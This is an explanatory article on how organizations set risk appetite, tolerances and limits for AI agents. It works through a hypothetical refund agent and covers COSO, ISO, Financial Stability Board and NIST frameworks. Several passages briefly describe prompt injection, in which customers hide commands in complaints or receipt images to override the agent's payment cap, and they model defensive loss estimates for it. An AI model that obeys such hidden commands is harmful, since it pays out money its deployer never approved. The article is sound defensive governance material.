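# How organizations decide how much risk to accept from AI agents

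## What do risk appetite, tolerance and limit mean, and what is an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through software tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text for a person to use. Companies now let agents issue refunds, change program code, move data and place orders. Some of those actions will be mistakes, and a company can only be sure of avoiding them by not using agents. Boards of directors and executives therefore have to decide how much failure they will accept, and of what kinds. This decision falls to the deployer, the organization that uses the agent, which is usually not the company that built the underlying model.

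Enterprise risk management, the discipline that deals with how much risk to run, is far older than AI. It uses the terms risk appetite, risk tolerance, risk limit and risk capacity, but the bodies that define them disagree on what they mean. This can cause problems for a company with agents. A director who approves a "tolerance" for a refund agent may believe she has capped losses, while the engineer who configures the agent takes it to mean a range around a performance target.

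### Appetite, tolerance, limit and capacity

One set of definitions comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private American body funded by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) is a framework for whole organizations. One of its twenty principles is to define a risk appetite, which management proposes and the board reviews and challenges. A later guide, also titled *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), which COSO produced with the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), explains how to apply the framework to environmental and social risks, and its glossary defines the terms.

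For years, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined its risk terms in *Risk management* (2009), better known as Guide 73, which it withdrew in November 2023. The replacement, ISO 31073, keeps Guide 73's definition of risk appetite word for word and changes its definition of risk tolerance only slightly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) is an identical national edition of ISO 31073. ISO's advice on managing risk is in a separate standard, ISO 31000. In that standard, ISO (2018) tells organizations to specify the amount and type of risk they may or may not take, without using the word "appetite". ISO is now preparing a third edition of ISO 31000.

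Financial regulators wrote their own definitions. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that reports to the G20 governments, wanted supervisors and banks to define the terms the same way. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) came out of the effort to tighten supervision of banks and insurers whose failure would endanger the financial system.

| Term | COSO and WBCSD | ISO vocabulary, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition | Financial Stability Board |
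|---|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | Types and amount of risk, broadly stated, that an organization will accept in pursuit of value | Amount and type of risk an organization is willing to pursue or retain | Total level and types of risk an institution will assume, within its capacity, to meet its objectives |
| Risk tolerance | Boundaries of acceptable variation in performance against business objectives | Readiness of an organization or interested party to bear residual risk in order to achieve its objectives | Deliberately not used |
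| Risk limit | No entry | No entry | Quantitative measures that divide the total appetite among business lines, risk categories and other levels |
| Risk capacity | Most risk an entity can absorb in pursuing its strategy | No entry | Most risk an institution can assume before it breaches constraints from capital, liquidity, operations and duties to customers and others |

The three nearly agree on appetite. An older COSO wording mentioned only a "broad-based amount" of risk. Adding types of risk improved it, because a retailer may accept many small refund errors but no leak of card numbers. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2018), a companion volume of invented cases, includes an example of an appetite statement. Delta Company, a gas distributor, is considering smart meters. Its management says Delta will pursue innovation that improves customer service and efficiency, unless the innovation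 might raise safety concerns or seriously disrupt the business. This statement names a gain worth taking risks for and some harms that rule a project out. Management could use it to turn down a proposal, but it has no numbers and isn't specific enough to configure a machine.

COSO and ISO define tolerance differently. For COSO, it is a boundary around results, and it can have two sides, because performance beyond expectations may worry a company as much as a shortfall. A two-sided boundary is useful for a refund agent, since an agent that wrongly refuses customers saves money, and a boundary on overpayment alone would miss the problem. For ISO, tolerance is a readiness to bear residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, which can include risk nobody has identified. A company can have this readiness without having set any boundary. So can an interested party such as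 a customer, which means a retailer and its customers may have different tolerances for the same agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses the word for a readiness to bear risk. To avoid confusion, the Financial Stability Board kept only "appetite" and "limits". In Informa Connect's *What is risk appetite and how does it differ from risk tolerance?*, the risk practitioner Norman Marks treats both appetite and tolerance as devices for telling whether a level of risk is acceptable. His view has merit, but a company still needs separate words for what its board declares and what a manager can check at the end of the month.

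Delta's case also shows that a tolerance depends on measurement. Its old meters record gas use only when somebody comes to read them, so the company cannot work out how much variation to accept in its customers' consumption. Similarly, a retailer that never checks whether its agent's refunds were owed can write down a tolerance for mistaken refunds but cannot tell whether they exceed it.

Only the Financial Stability Board defines a limit. It says limits should be measurable, specific and based on forward-looking assumptions. They should not be overly complicated or subjective, and a bank should not simply copy them from its peers or default to the regulator's minimum. The Board also asks institutions to consider how risks in different parts of the business interact, because losses that look small individually can occur at the same time.

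Its idea of capacity includes more than money. The constraints it lists include technical infrastructure, risk management capabilities and expertise. By that standard, a rich retailer has less capacity than its finances alone would indicate if nobody there can reconstruct what its agent did.

A usable vocabulary for agents has to borrow from all of these. Risk appetite is the kinds and broad amount of risk an organization is willing to take to achieve its aims. Risk tolerance, following COSO, is the boundary of acceptable results for one objective or activity. A risk limit is a measurable bound on one activity that triggers a predetermined response when the activity reaches it. This definition adds the response to the Financial Stability Board's version because, if crossing a limit is only reported, an agent keeps running until somebody reads the report. Risk capacity, in the plainest sense,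 is the largest loss an organization could absorb and still operate.

### What makes an agent different

Most AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue a passage plausibly. On its own, the model can only produce text. Software around it supplies a goal, the relevant information and a list of tools, such as an order lookup or a payment command. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there, and the process repeats until the task ends or a rule stops it.

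A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent issues 20,000 refunds a month, averaging 60 dollars each and capped at 500 dollars. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the claim against the refund policy and sends the money. A mistake therefore means a wrong payment, whereas if the model only drafted replies for a clerk to approve, a mistake would take up a minute of the clerk's time.

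An agent's error may also be one of many. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026), a short guide for business leaders, stresses that agents decide faster than people can review, act across several systems at once and spread errors at the same speed. The guide offers no incident data, but the argument is convincing without it. The damage from a fault depends on how many refunds go out before somebody notices the first bad one, and on what the agent can access. The guide warns against agents that inherit access to everything their owner can see. A refund agent that can also edit customer accounts has a longer reach, meaning that one failure can affect more people, records or systems before anyone stops it.

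An agent also does not behave the same way every time. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software commonly picks among them partly at random, so two customers with the same broken lamp can get different answers. Even when the deployer turns the randomness down, a small change in a customer's wording can change the result. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence about the next thousand cases. Baylor University also describes a slower problem, in which an agent's actions move away from the original intent as its inputs change. For example, the claims that arrive after Christmas differ from those the retailer tested in June.

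The model can change as well. Most deployers rent it over the internet from its developer, who may revise or retire it. The retailer's agent then has the same name and instructions but a different pattern of mistakes, and the error rate the retailer measured in the spring is for a system it no longer runs. Banks have faced a similar problem, and the Financial Stability Board expects their risk frameworks to cover outside suppliers that they do not directly control.

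Some people want the agent to fail. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, with no dependable barrier between them, so a customer can hide a command in a complaint or in the image of a receipt. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Someone who finds a message that works will send it again, so a low error rate among honest customers is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail once a working message starts to circulate.

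None of these properties is wholly new. A conventional program that refunds any purchase under 50 dollars within thirty days also acts, and does so quickly. But engineers can read its rules, the same input gives the same result, and its errors are consistent enough to trace. Those rules also make it rigid, so it cannot judge whether a photograph shows a broken lamp.

An employee with authority to spend can judge that. But employees are also inconsistent, and swindlers fool them, so companies limit how much each person may approve, assign a supervisor, and can dismiss people who do badly. Much of the protection, though, isn't written into the policy. A clerk can handle only so many claims in a day, may grow suspicious at the tenth identical story, and usually doesn't make the same mistake as the clerk at the next desk. Giving an agent the clerk's 500-dollar ceiling does not give it those protections.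 The ceiling limits the size of each bad refund but not how many there are. If a single model handles every claim, one fault in it can produce the same wrong decision everywhere, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

In some ways an agent is easier to control than a department, because a deployer can record every step it takes and cut off its access at once. Most managers cannot do that with a department. Baylor University suggests that executives ask whether they could list all their agents now, trace every action of the past 24 hours and revoke any agent's access within minutes. These abilities are some of what a company needs to enforce a risk limit, and without them its agents are effectively unsupervised.

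### The refund agent's limit, and what goes into it

For the retailer, an appetite might read, "We accept small refund errors that we can correct, in exchange for quicker service. We do not accept exposure of customers' payment data, or any scheme that lets outsiders draw money from us repeatedly." A tolerance for the same agent might be that, over a month, money paid to people who were not owed it stays below a stated share of all refunds, and wrongful refusals stay below a stated share of valid claims. Under a limit, payments might stop when the agent's refunds in one day reach a stated total, and resume only after a named manager reviews the latest cases.

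The manager can check the limit at any hour, because the payment system records what it has paid. Checking the tolerance is harder, because somebody has to examine a sample of cases and find out what each customer was owed. The limit therefore uses total refunds, which are easy to measure, as a stand-in for the money lost, which is what the retailer cares about.

The stated total in that limit rests on a judgement about what loss is worth bearing and an estimate of what loss will occur. The judgement includes how much mistaken payment to accept in exchange for quicker service, and whether it is worse to pay a cheat or to turn away an honest customer. These questions are about what the retailer values, and the people who answer for the company have the authority to settle them. The estimate covers how often the agent will err if it runs up to that total, how large the errors will be, and how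 much money will leave the account before the stop takes effect. A board's authority to set the daily total does not let it decide any of these quantities.

ISO 31000 separates estimating a risk from deciding how much risk to accept. Organizations first set criteria that reflect their values, objectives and resources, then analyse the likelihood and severity of various consequences, and only then compare the analysis with the criteria. In practice, the two get mixed. A cautious analyst may pad an estimate because she thinks the board is too bold, and a board that wants the agent running by spring may find a low estimate persuasive. ISO warns that opinions, biases and assumptions can influence the analysis, and that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is especially a problem when the consequences are severe. If the estimate is wrong, the limit allows a different loss from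 the one the board meant to accept, even if everyone follows it exactly. How much margin to leave for such errors is also a value judgement, and ISO recommends that analysts document their assumptions and doubts and share them with the people making that judgement.

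## How does a board's statement become a limit on an agent?

When the retailer's board accepts "small refund errors that we can correct", nobody yet knows what number to enter in the payment system. Several groups turn the board's statement into that number, and each produces its own kind of document or setting. For the refund agent, the chain might look like this, although in a small firm one person may do two or three of the jobs.

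| Who decides | What they produce | The refund agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Risk appetite statement | Small, correctable errors are acceptable; exposure of payment data is not |
| Executive committee | Tolerances | Monthly ceilings on the share of money paid in error and the share of valid claims refused |
| Risk or AI committee | A tier for each proposed use | High, because the agent sends money without a person seeing each claim |
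| Business owner, here the head of customer service | Signed acceptance of the residual risk | The department bears the cost of mistaken refunds for a year |
| Engineers | Permissions, spending caps, approval steps, stop conditions | The agent can read orders and pay up to 500 dollars a claim, cannot read card numbers, and stops at a daily total |

### From the boardroom to the payment system

A board can write a separate appetite for AI or add AI to its existing statement. In *IMHO*, an opinion piece for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, Kolich (2025) recommends using the existing statement. The British government prefers a specific appetite for AI, and its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) advises departments to align that appetite with their wider one and, ideally, to have the departmental board sign it off. Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest retail bank, combines the two approaches.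 According to *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), the bank classes AI as a "material risk type", and its board sets an appetite for all material risks every year. A separate entry makes AI harder for directors to overlook. But if an agent wrongly pays a refund, the error may then count against both the AI appetite and the fraud appetite, and somebody has to decide which one governs.

An appetite statement usually records what the directors concluded but not why. The retailer's board may have accepted refund errors because customers were leaving for a faster rival, or because the finance director expected the errors to cost less than the clerks. The executives who turn the statement into tolerances need to know which reason it was. If the rival closes, the first reason no longer applies, but the tolerance stays in force until someone remembers the reason for it.

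Committees sort proposed uses into risk tiers so they can focus on the dangerous ones. In its *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026), the Jersey Financial Services Commission expects only light controls on low-impact productivity tools. Commonwealth Bank screens each idea before development begins and sends the riskier ones to specialists and senior leaders for further review. A tier can also have a direct technical effect. At the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), AI systems that assessors rate as high-risk "are unsanctioned and may be blocked or restricted".

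Tiers often rest on a score, which leaves out much of the information about a risk. Under the British toolkit, a team rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. *Purpose of the Toolkit*, a condensed version from the government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), attaches sums of money to the impact ratings. A 90 percent chance of losing £5,000 rates 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, while a 4 percent chance of losing £2 million rates 1 and 5, so both risks score 5. But the expected loss, probability multiplied by cost, is £4,500 for the first and £80,000 for the second. The likelihood scale also suits agents badly, because it rates whether something will happen. An agent handling 20,000 refunds a month is certain to make some mistakes, and the business owner needs to know how many and how large.

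The business owner then decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The toolkit also lists the options of avoiding the risk, limiting it or transferring part of it to someone else. Acceptance means little unless the person signing has the budget to pay for failures and the authority to switch the agent off. It also reflects the system as it was on the day of signing, when the safeguards may have existed only in a design document.

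Finally, engineers turn the acceptance into software settings. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a single-author proposal for evaluating company agents, stresses that a control must work before an action takes effect. For example, a finance agent may prepare a 75,000-dollar payment, but the software should hold it until the required approval arrives. A log of the payment helps an investigator afterwards but does not bring the money back. The proposal reports no deployment results, though the difference between blocking a payment and recording it does not depend on them. This difference also explains why it matters where a rule is enforced. If the 500-dollar cap exists only as an instruction to the language model, the model may fail to follow it, or a customer's hidden command may override it, whereas a check in the payment software applies whatever the model writes.

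The engineers also have to settle questions that nobody above them considered, such as when a "day" ends and whether queued payments count towards the total. If ten copies of the agent run at once and each keeps its own count, the retailer has allowed ten times the loss it intended, even though every document in the chain looks correct.

Bad news can also get lost on its way back up to the board. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is for companies that develop advanced AI, but its point about hierarchy applies to any large employer. Managers at each level have incentives to perform well and report good news, so senior executives may receive only a small fraction of what they need to judge a risk. An engineer who knows about the ten separate counts may tell her manager that the cap "mostly works", and the quarterly report may then show the board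 a green square for the cap.

### What organizations have published

Few organizations publish a risk appetite that mentions AI. Future Campus' *AI at the Gates* describes a scan of public risk documents from 37 universities in 12 countries that found few appetite statements specific to AI. The scan used a convenience sample, and some universities may keep such statements private. Commonwealth Bank publishes its process but not the wording of its appetite. Its chief AI officer hints at the direction in the bank's *Done right, AI is 'invisible'* (2026), where he calls excessive caution a risk and wants an appetite that "enables us to test things".

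Heriot-Watt University's *Risk Appetite Statement* (2025) gives AI no separate category because the Scottish university expects it to affect every category. The university is "open in regard to Infrastructure risks", which include the use of AI in that infrastructure. It "remains cautious" about storing and handling personal data, even as it plans for more AI. Staff rate risks, and each adjective sets the highest rating the university accepts, which is major for "open", moderate for "cautious" and low for "averse".

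This makes the statement more usable than a general declaration of good intentions, but it still leaves a project team wide discretion. An agent that answers students' questions from their records involves both infrastructure and personal data, so a major risk would be within the appetite for one and outside the appetite for the other, and the statement does not rank them. Risks are also rated after accounting for safeguards, so a team that rates its own safeguards generously can bring almost any project within appetite.

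CDDO offers departments sample wording to adapt. On financial risk, an "averse" department has "No appetite for any financial impact or loss from the AI solution", whereas an "eager" one accepts the possibility of losses "with controls". On disputes over automated decisions, "averse" means "Zero appetite where third parties could contest an AI decision or outcome". Taken literally, either averse position would rule out the refund agent, because it will sometimes pay the wrong person and some customers will dispute a refusal. The levels in between differ by words such as "minimal" and "cautious" and give no amounts, although the toolkit calls for "clearly defined and measurable levels of risk appetite".

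Engineers could apply the Reserve Bank of Australia's *AI Transparency Statement* more easily, even though it is not an appetite statement. The central bank deploys no AI that the public interacts with directly, and it does not use AI output "in ways that significantly impact the public, without human review". That rules out a refund agent that acts on its own, without requiring scores. However, the bank introduces this part with "At this time", so it is describing its present practice without promising to continue it. A rule of this kind also does not settle how much error is acceptable in the uses it permits.

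Many boards' risk statements don't mention AI, so their staff have to argue from general language. None of the nine categories in the City of Greater Geelong's *Council Risk Appetite Statement* (2025) mentions it. The Australian council has "no appetite" for privacy or cybersecurity breaches, but it tolerates "controlled risks when adopting new systems". An official who wants an agent to read residents' emails could cite the tolerance for new systems, and a colleague could object on privacy grounds.

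### The three lines model and exceptions

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, also called by its older name, the three lines of defence. The managers who run an activity and benefit from it own its risks. Risk and compliance staff supply the method, advise the owners and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board's audit committee, so that no manager they examine can suppress the result. *Risk and capital management* (2025), from the British bank NatWest Group, describes a typical arrangement in which the chief risk officer owns the framework and the board approves it each year. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, recommends adapting the model to AI, according to Altiorem's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, a summary of the bank's report.

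Campos and colleagues argue that the executive in charge of the risk process should not also make the risk decisions, because senior managers feel the pressure of deadlines and performance targets. At Commonwealth Bank, an employee who did not develop a model has to review it before deployment.

Agents make it less clear who holds the first of these roles. The head of customer service is accountable for the refund agent's losses, but engineers control its settings, and the model's developer can change its behaviour from outside the company. If she cannot lower the cap without waiting for an engineer, she owns the risk in name only. One sensible division is to make her responsible for how much the agent may lose and the engineering manager responsible for whether the cap works. Risk staff also need enough technical knowledge to read a list of permissions. Otherwise, they can only challenge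 the engineers' description.

Auditors have the same problem. Campos and colleagues note that internal audit teams may lack technical expertise and that most industries also hire outside specialists. The University of Otago's *AI Governance Policy* makes the council's audit and risk committee responsible for ensuring that audits cover AI, and divides the rest of the oversight among three other committees. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests that audit committees in British government ask whether the organization is clear about why it uses AI and what risks it must manage. Those are reasonable opening questions, but the answers would not reveal the ten separate counts. An auditor would find that fault by running several copies of the agent in a test system and trying to exceed the daily total.

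Somebody must also be able to grant exceptions. After Christmas, honest customers may return so many presents that refunds reach the daily limit by noon. In Geelong, a risk steering committee must approve any risk outside the council's appetite, and the chief executive reports every year on whether the council has stayed within it. Heriot-Watt expects to approve some proposals outside its appetite and documents each decision, along with any extra monitoring. Both procedures suit proposals that can wait for a meeting, but an agent may reach its limit on a Saturday and need a decision that day.

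The retailer could let a duty manager raise the daily total once, by a fixed amount, until Monday morning, and send any larger request to the risk committee. Only the board should be able to relax the ban on exposing payment data, because the board set it. No one should approve their own request for an exception, and the software should enforce this by requiring a second person to confirm any change to the cap. Exceptions also need an end date so that temporary limits don't become permanent. Alerts are common but offer weaker protection. Risk.net, a trade publication, reports on its *Risk appetite* page that 71 percent of banks in its research automate the escalation of appetite breaches.

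### Key risk indicators and control indicators

A limit takes effect only when the agent reaches it, so companies get some warning by watching key risk indicators, which measure whether risk is rising towards the limit. Campos and colleagues pair each of these with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards are working. If the risk indicator passes a threshold, the control indicator must meet a threshold of its own. If it cannot, the developer stops until it can.

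Campos and colleagues give a fictional example about a model's skill at hacking. Once the model solves 60 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a cybersecurity test, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of 500 million dollars in economic damage below 1 percent. The risk a company will tolerate and the threshold it sets for the risk indicator, here the Cybench score, together determine the minimum strength of its safeguards. The researchers concede that linking a test score to real damage in this way remains difficult.

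A retailer has an easier task, because its losses are in dollars and it sees claims every day. One useful pair for the refund agent concerns prompt injection, the hidden commands that dishonest customers place in their messages. The risk indicator is the number of attempts each week, N. The control indicator is the share of test attacks that the safeguards stop, k. If each successful attack costs s dollars, then:

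expected weekly loss = N × (1 − k) × s

Suppose the retailer will tolerate an expected loss of 500 dollars a week from such attacks, and each success costs the full 500-dollar cap. The safeguards can then miss one attack a week on average, so they must stop at least 98 percent of attacks if there are 50 attempts a week, and 99.5 percent if there are 200. The rule might therefore be that when attempts pass 200 a week, the agent may keep paying without approval only if the safeguards have stopped at least 99.5 percent of recent test attacks. Otherwise, a clerk must approve every payment.

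The pair has two weaknesses. Staff can count only the attempts they notice, so if a new trick gets past the filters, the retailer loses money while the risk indicator stays flat. A person should therefore check a random sample of paid claims too. The calculation also gives only an average. A message that works can spread within an afternoon, so the retailer will still need the daily total to stop the payments.

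### Staged autonomy

The retailer can give the agent more independence in stages. At first, the agent can suggest decisions for a clerk to make. Later, it can carry out refunds once a clerk approves them, and eventually it can act alone within limits. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report, similarly advises financial institutions to match human oversight to a system's autonomy and to the materiality and risk of its use.

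While the agent only makes suggestions, the retailer can gather evidence cheaply. Clerks should decide a sample of claims before they see the agent's suggestions, because they may otherwise follow them. A senior employee then examines the disagreements, some of which will be the clerk's mistakes. The retailer can give the agent more authority once its errors stay within tolerance, even on a pessimistic estimate from the sample, and it has withstood deliberate attacks.

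Human approval is weaker evidence that an agent is accurate than it seems. The agent issues 20,000 refunds a month, or about 670 a day, and reviewing a day's refunds at one minute each would take a clerk more than eleven hours. A clerk with that workload will start approving refunds without reading them, so a 99 percent approval rate may mean that the agent is accurate or that nobody is checking. The retailer can test this by adding known bad claims to the queue and counting how many the clerks stop. Risk.net reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have questioned human approval as a way of governing AI and put more weight on keeping overall accountability.

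Promotion can also apply to one kind of action at a time. Sure would automate some actions, require one or two approvals for others, and never delegate still others. The retailer could let the agent issue store credit on its own before letting it send cash, since an employee can cancel unspent credit but may never recover a bank transfer. It could also start with claims below 50 dollars.

Demotion should need much less evidence than promotion, and software should carry it out. The agent should drop back a stage if its control indicator falls below the threshold, money goes missing without explanation or the log has gaps. It should also drop back when the developer changes the model or an engineer adds a tool, even if nothing has gone wrong. Commonwealth Bank may require a new independent review and approval after a model update, depending on how significant the change is. Demotion also requires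 staff who can take the work back. A retailer that dismissed its refund clerks after promoting the agent has nobody to approve claims, so its managers will be reluctant to demote the agent when they most need to.

### Limits that nobody chose

Many limits come from outside this chain. For example, the retailer copied the refund agent's 500-dollar cap from its clerks' spending authority, and no one considered whether that amount suited an agent.

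A vendor's preset permissions can have the same effect. The vendor has a reason to choose broad access because it wants its product to work on the first day, and it doesn't know how much risk the buyer will accept. If the retailer installs a refund product and never fills in the optional daily total, the daily limit is in practice the balance of the account that pays the refunds.

Teams also buy agents themselves. Purchasing rules are generally based on price, so a manager may be able to put a 30-dollar monthly subscription on a company card and then connect the product to the customer database. The Reserve Bank of Australia addresses this by restricting staff to approved tools and examining outside suppliers, and it keeps a register of the AI applications it builds. A handbook from Singapore's financial industry also recommends keeping an inventory, according to *Singapore MAS consortium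 releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. This recommendation does not show how many firms have a complete list.

Agents that employees build for themselves are the hardest to find. Commonwealth Bank's public account of its controls expressly excludes "the creation of AI assistants by employees for internal use", though the bank may have rules for these assistants elsewhere. If such an agent runs under an employee's login, it has the limits the IT department set for that person, perhaps years earlier and for a different job. UTS bans unsanctioned systems on its own devices and on personal devices that staff use for university work, though the ban is harder to enforce on devices it does not manage.

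Campos and colleagues observe that AI developers who never state a risk tolerance still set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and that outsiders can rarely tell what it is. Organizations that deploy agents also set one this way, and their own directors may not know what it is. The directors can infer it from the agents' settings. For each agent, engineers list how much it could pay out, delete or disclose before anyone would stop it, and the board decides whether it would have approved that amount.

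## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework leave for leaders to decide?

A company that wants to set its risk tolerance deliberately, rather than leave it implied by an agent's settings, can start from a published framework. The best known in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote after Congress directed it to in 2020. The framework covers all kinds of AI systems, and organizations may adopt all of it, part of it or none. It would help the retailer organize nearly every decision about its refund agent, but NIST expects the retailer to decide for itself how much loss to accept.

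### Four functions that depend on a tolerance

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets up the policies, responsibilities and culture it needs to manage risk. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system, and under Manage, it responds to the risks it has found. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and Map, continue to Measure or Manage, and repeat the process as circumstances change. Each function contains numbered outcomes, and the ones below either mention risk tolerance or are hard to achieve without it.

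| Outcome | What NIST asks for | The refund agent's version | What leaders still have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3 | Procedures that match the amount of risk management to the organization's tolerance | More testing than for a tool that drafts emails | How much testing a given tolerance calls for |
| Govern 2.3 | Executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk | A named executive answers for letting the agent pay customers | Which losses she may accept without asking the board |
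| Map 1.5 | Tolerances that the organization has determined and documented | Written ceilings on mistaken payments and wrongful refusals | The ceilings |
| Measure 2.6 | A demonstration that residual risk is within tolerance and that the system can fail safely | Test results compared with the ceilings | How much evidence is enough |
| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead | Approval, delay or refusal of the launch | The error rate that would rule out a launch |
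| Manage 1.4 | A record of the residual risks to buyers and end users | A list of the ways customers could still lose money or data | Whether customers should bear those risks |
| Manage 2.4 | Ways to override or switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and people responsible for doing so | A stop control and a manager on duty who may use it | What triggers the stop |

The full text of Map 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Because NIST, like ISO, defines tolerance as a readiness to bear risk, the retailer could arguably satisfy Map 1.5 by writing "We have a low tolerance for refund errors." But Measure 2.6 requires its staff to show that the residual risk does not exceed the tolerance, and they cannot compare a measured error rate of 0.8 percent with the word "low". The retailer therefore needs a boundary of the kind COSO describes by the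 time testing starts, although NIST's definition does not require one.

Manage 1.4 raises a similar difficulty because it defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. The retailer can add up overpayments in dollars, but wrongful refusals and leaked addresses have no obvious dollar value, so its leaders must either assign them one or set a separate tolerance for each.

Manage 2.4 also leaves a gap because it covers only systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. An agent can perform as the retailer intended and still cost too much. If the number of claims doubles after Christmas and the error rate stays the same, mistaken payments double too. The retailer therefore has to write its own stop condition in terms of money.

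NIST comes closest to setting a minimum standard in its advice on priorities. It says that when a system's risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, the organization should safely stop developing and using the system until it can manage the risks well enough. An agent that is leaking card numbers would meet that description on most readings. A fraud ring that takes 3,000 dollars a week is harder to classify, because NIST does not say how large a harm must be to count as "significant" or "severe".

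### The tolerance NIST does not set

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" (Section 1.2.2). It tells organizations to follow any guidelines their sector or profession already has. A bank, for instance, can consult the US national bank regulator's framework for examiners, which includes illustrative risk tiers for AI and agents (OCC, 2026). Where no guidelines exist, organizations "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but the section does not explain what would make a tolerance reasonable. It says organizations can use the framework to manage risks once they have defined a tolerance.

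In the same section, NIST acknowledges that organizations may be unable to specify a tolerance for some uses of AI, and that a framework like its own may be "not yet readily applicable" to them. This could be true of one part of a system and not another, as with the refund agent. The retailer can say how many dollars of mistaken refunds it will accept in a month, but it will struggle to name an acceptable number of customers whose payment data the agent exposes, partly because those customers would suffer much of the harm and never agreed to a number.

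NIST has good reasons not to prescribe a tolerance. The retailer's agent pays out 1.2 million dollars a month, so if 1 percent of that goes to the wrong people, the loss is 12,000 dollars, which may be less than the agent saves. If a hospital's agent placed 20,000 medication orders a month with the same error rate, 200 would be wrong. No single percentage suits both. NIST also expects tolerances to change as systems, policies and norms change, and a figure from January 2023 would have been a guess about the agents of 2026. NIST could not enforce a figure anyway, because its guidance is voluntary. A federal agency also cannot settle a retailer's values, and NIST observes that while analysis can reveal a trade-off, for instance between accuracy and privacy, the right balance depends on the values at stake.

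The objection is that the hardest step, deciding how much risk to accept, comes before the method starts. A company that can already say how much money it will accept being paid out by mistake, over what period, and who will bear the loss has done much of the difficult thinking. A small firm with no risk staff and no record of past errors is told to set a reasonable limit, then given a detailed process that depends on that limit.

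The company's risk tolerance also affects how hard it looks for problems. Under Govern 1.3, an organization with a high tolerance can justify less risk management. Under Measure 1.3, it consults outside experts and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". If the retailer sets its tolerance too high, it may test less and consult fewer people, and so be less likely to discover the mistake.

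The objection is stronger as a complaint that the framework lacks a full method for setting a tolerance than as a demand for a number. NIST could show companies how to arrive at a percentage without choosing one for them, and the framework already contains parts of such a method. NIST says that managing the risk of a system that replaces human work requires a baseline for comparison, which for the retailer could be its clerks' error rate. In Map 3.2, NIST asks organizations to examine the financial and other harm that errors would cause them. The retailer could use the baseline and its estimate of harm to set a provisional tolerance, run the agent in suggestion-only mode, and revise the tolerance as it learns more.

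This kind of repetition fits NIST's advice, but a team whose agent exceeds the ceiling may find it easier to raise the ceiling than to fix the agent. The retailer can make that harder by recording the tolerance and the reasons for it before any results arrive, and by requiring the executive responsible under Govern 2.3 to sign any increase.

### What the Playbook and the profiles add

NIST also publishes an online Playbook that suggests actions for each outcome in the framework. Users may borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to their industry or interests. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses the Playbook even if it ignored every suggestion about risk tolerance.

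Profiles adapt the framework to a particular setting or technology. NIST released its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the profile identifies twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests more than two hundred actions. This list could help the retailer notice a risk for which it hasn't set a tolerance, but the retailer would still have to choose the tolerance.

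*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. It makes Map 1.5 a minimum expectation and restates it as a duty to "set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks". Organizations following the profile should also check this step, along with the other high-priority ones, whenever they decide whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. This makes the tolerance a condition of launch, whereas under Map 1.5 alone an organization could record its tolerance and never use it. But the example in the profile's summary is NIST's rule about stopping when risk is unacceptable, so organizations still have to work out what "unacceptable" means.

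The profile is mainly for developers of large models, but it is also meant to help deployers judge whether a developer has followed good practice. One of its principles helps deployers directly: an organization should take on a risk management task if it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or much more of them than others in the supply chain. On that principle, the retailer should set the tolerance for mistaken refunds because it knows what each customer was owed. The developer, which knows when it will change the model, should warn the retailer of changes that could affect those refunds.

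### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Unlike with NIST's framework, organizations can be certified against it. An accredited body examines the organization's management system, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The standard requires organizations to assess risks and, where a system could seriously affect people or society, to assess those effects too. An annex lists 38 controls.

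Like the NIST framework, the standard does not say how much risk is too much. Dhiman explains that it governs an organization's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A certificate would be some evidence that the retailer has a procedure for assessing its refund agent and follows it. But the retailer could have earned the certificate with a daily limit of 5,000 dollars or 500,000, provided it followed that procedure, so the certificate does not prove to a business customer that the limit is prudent.

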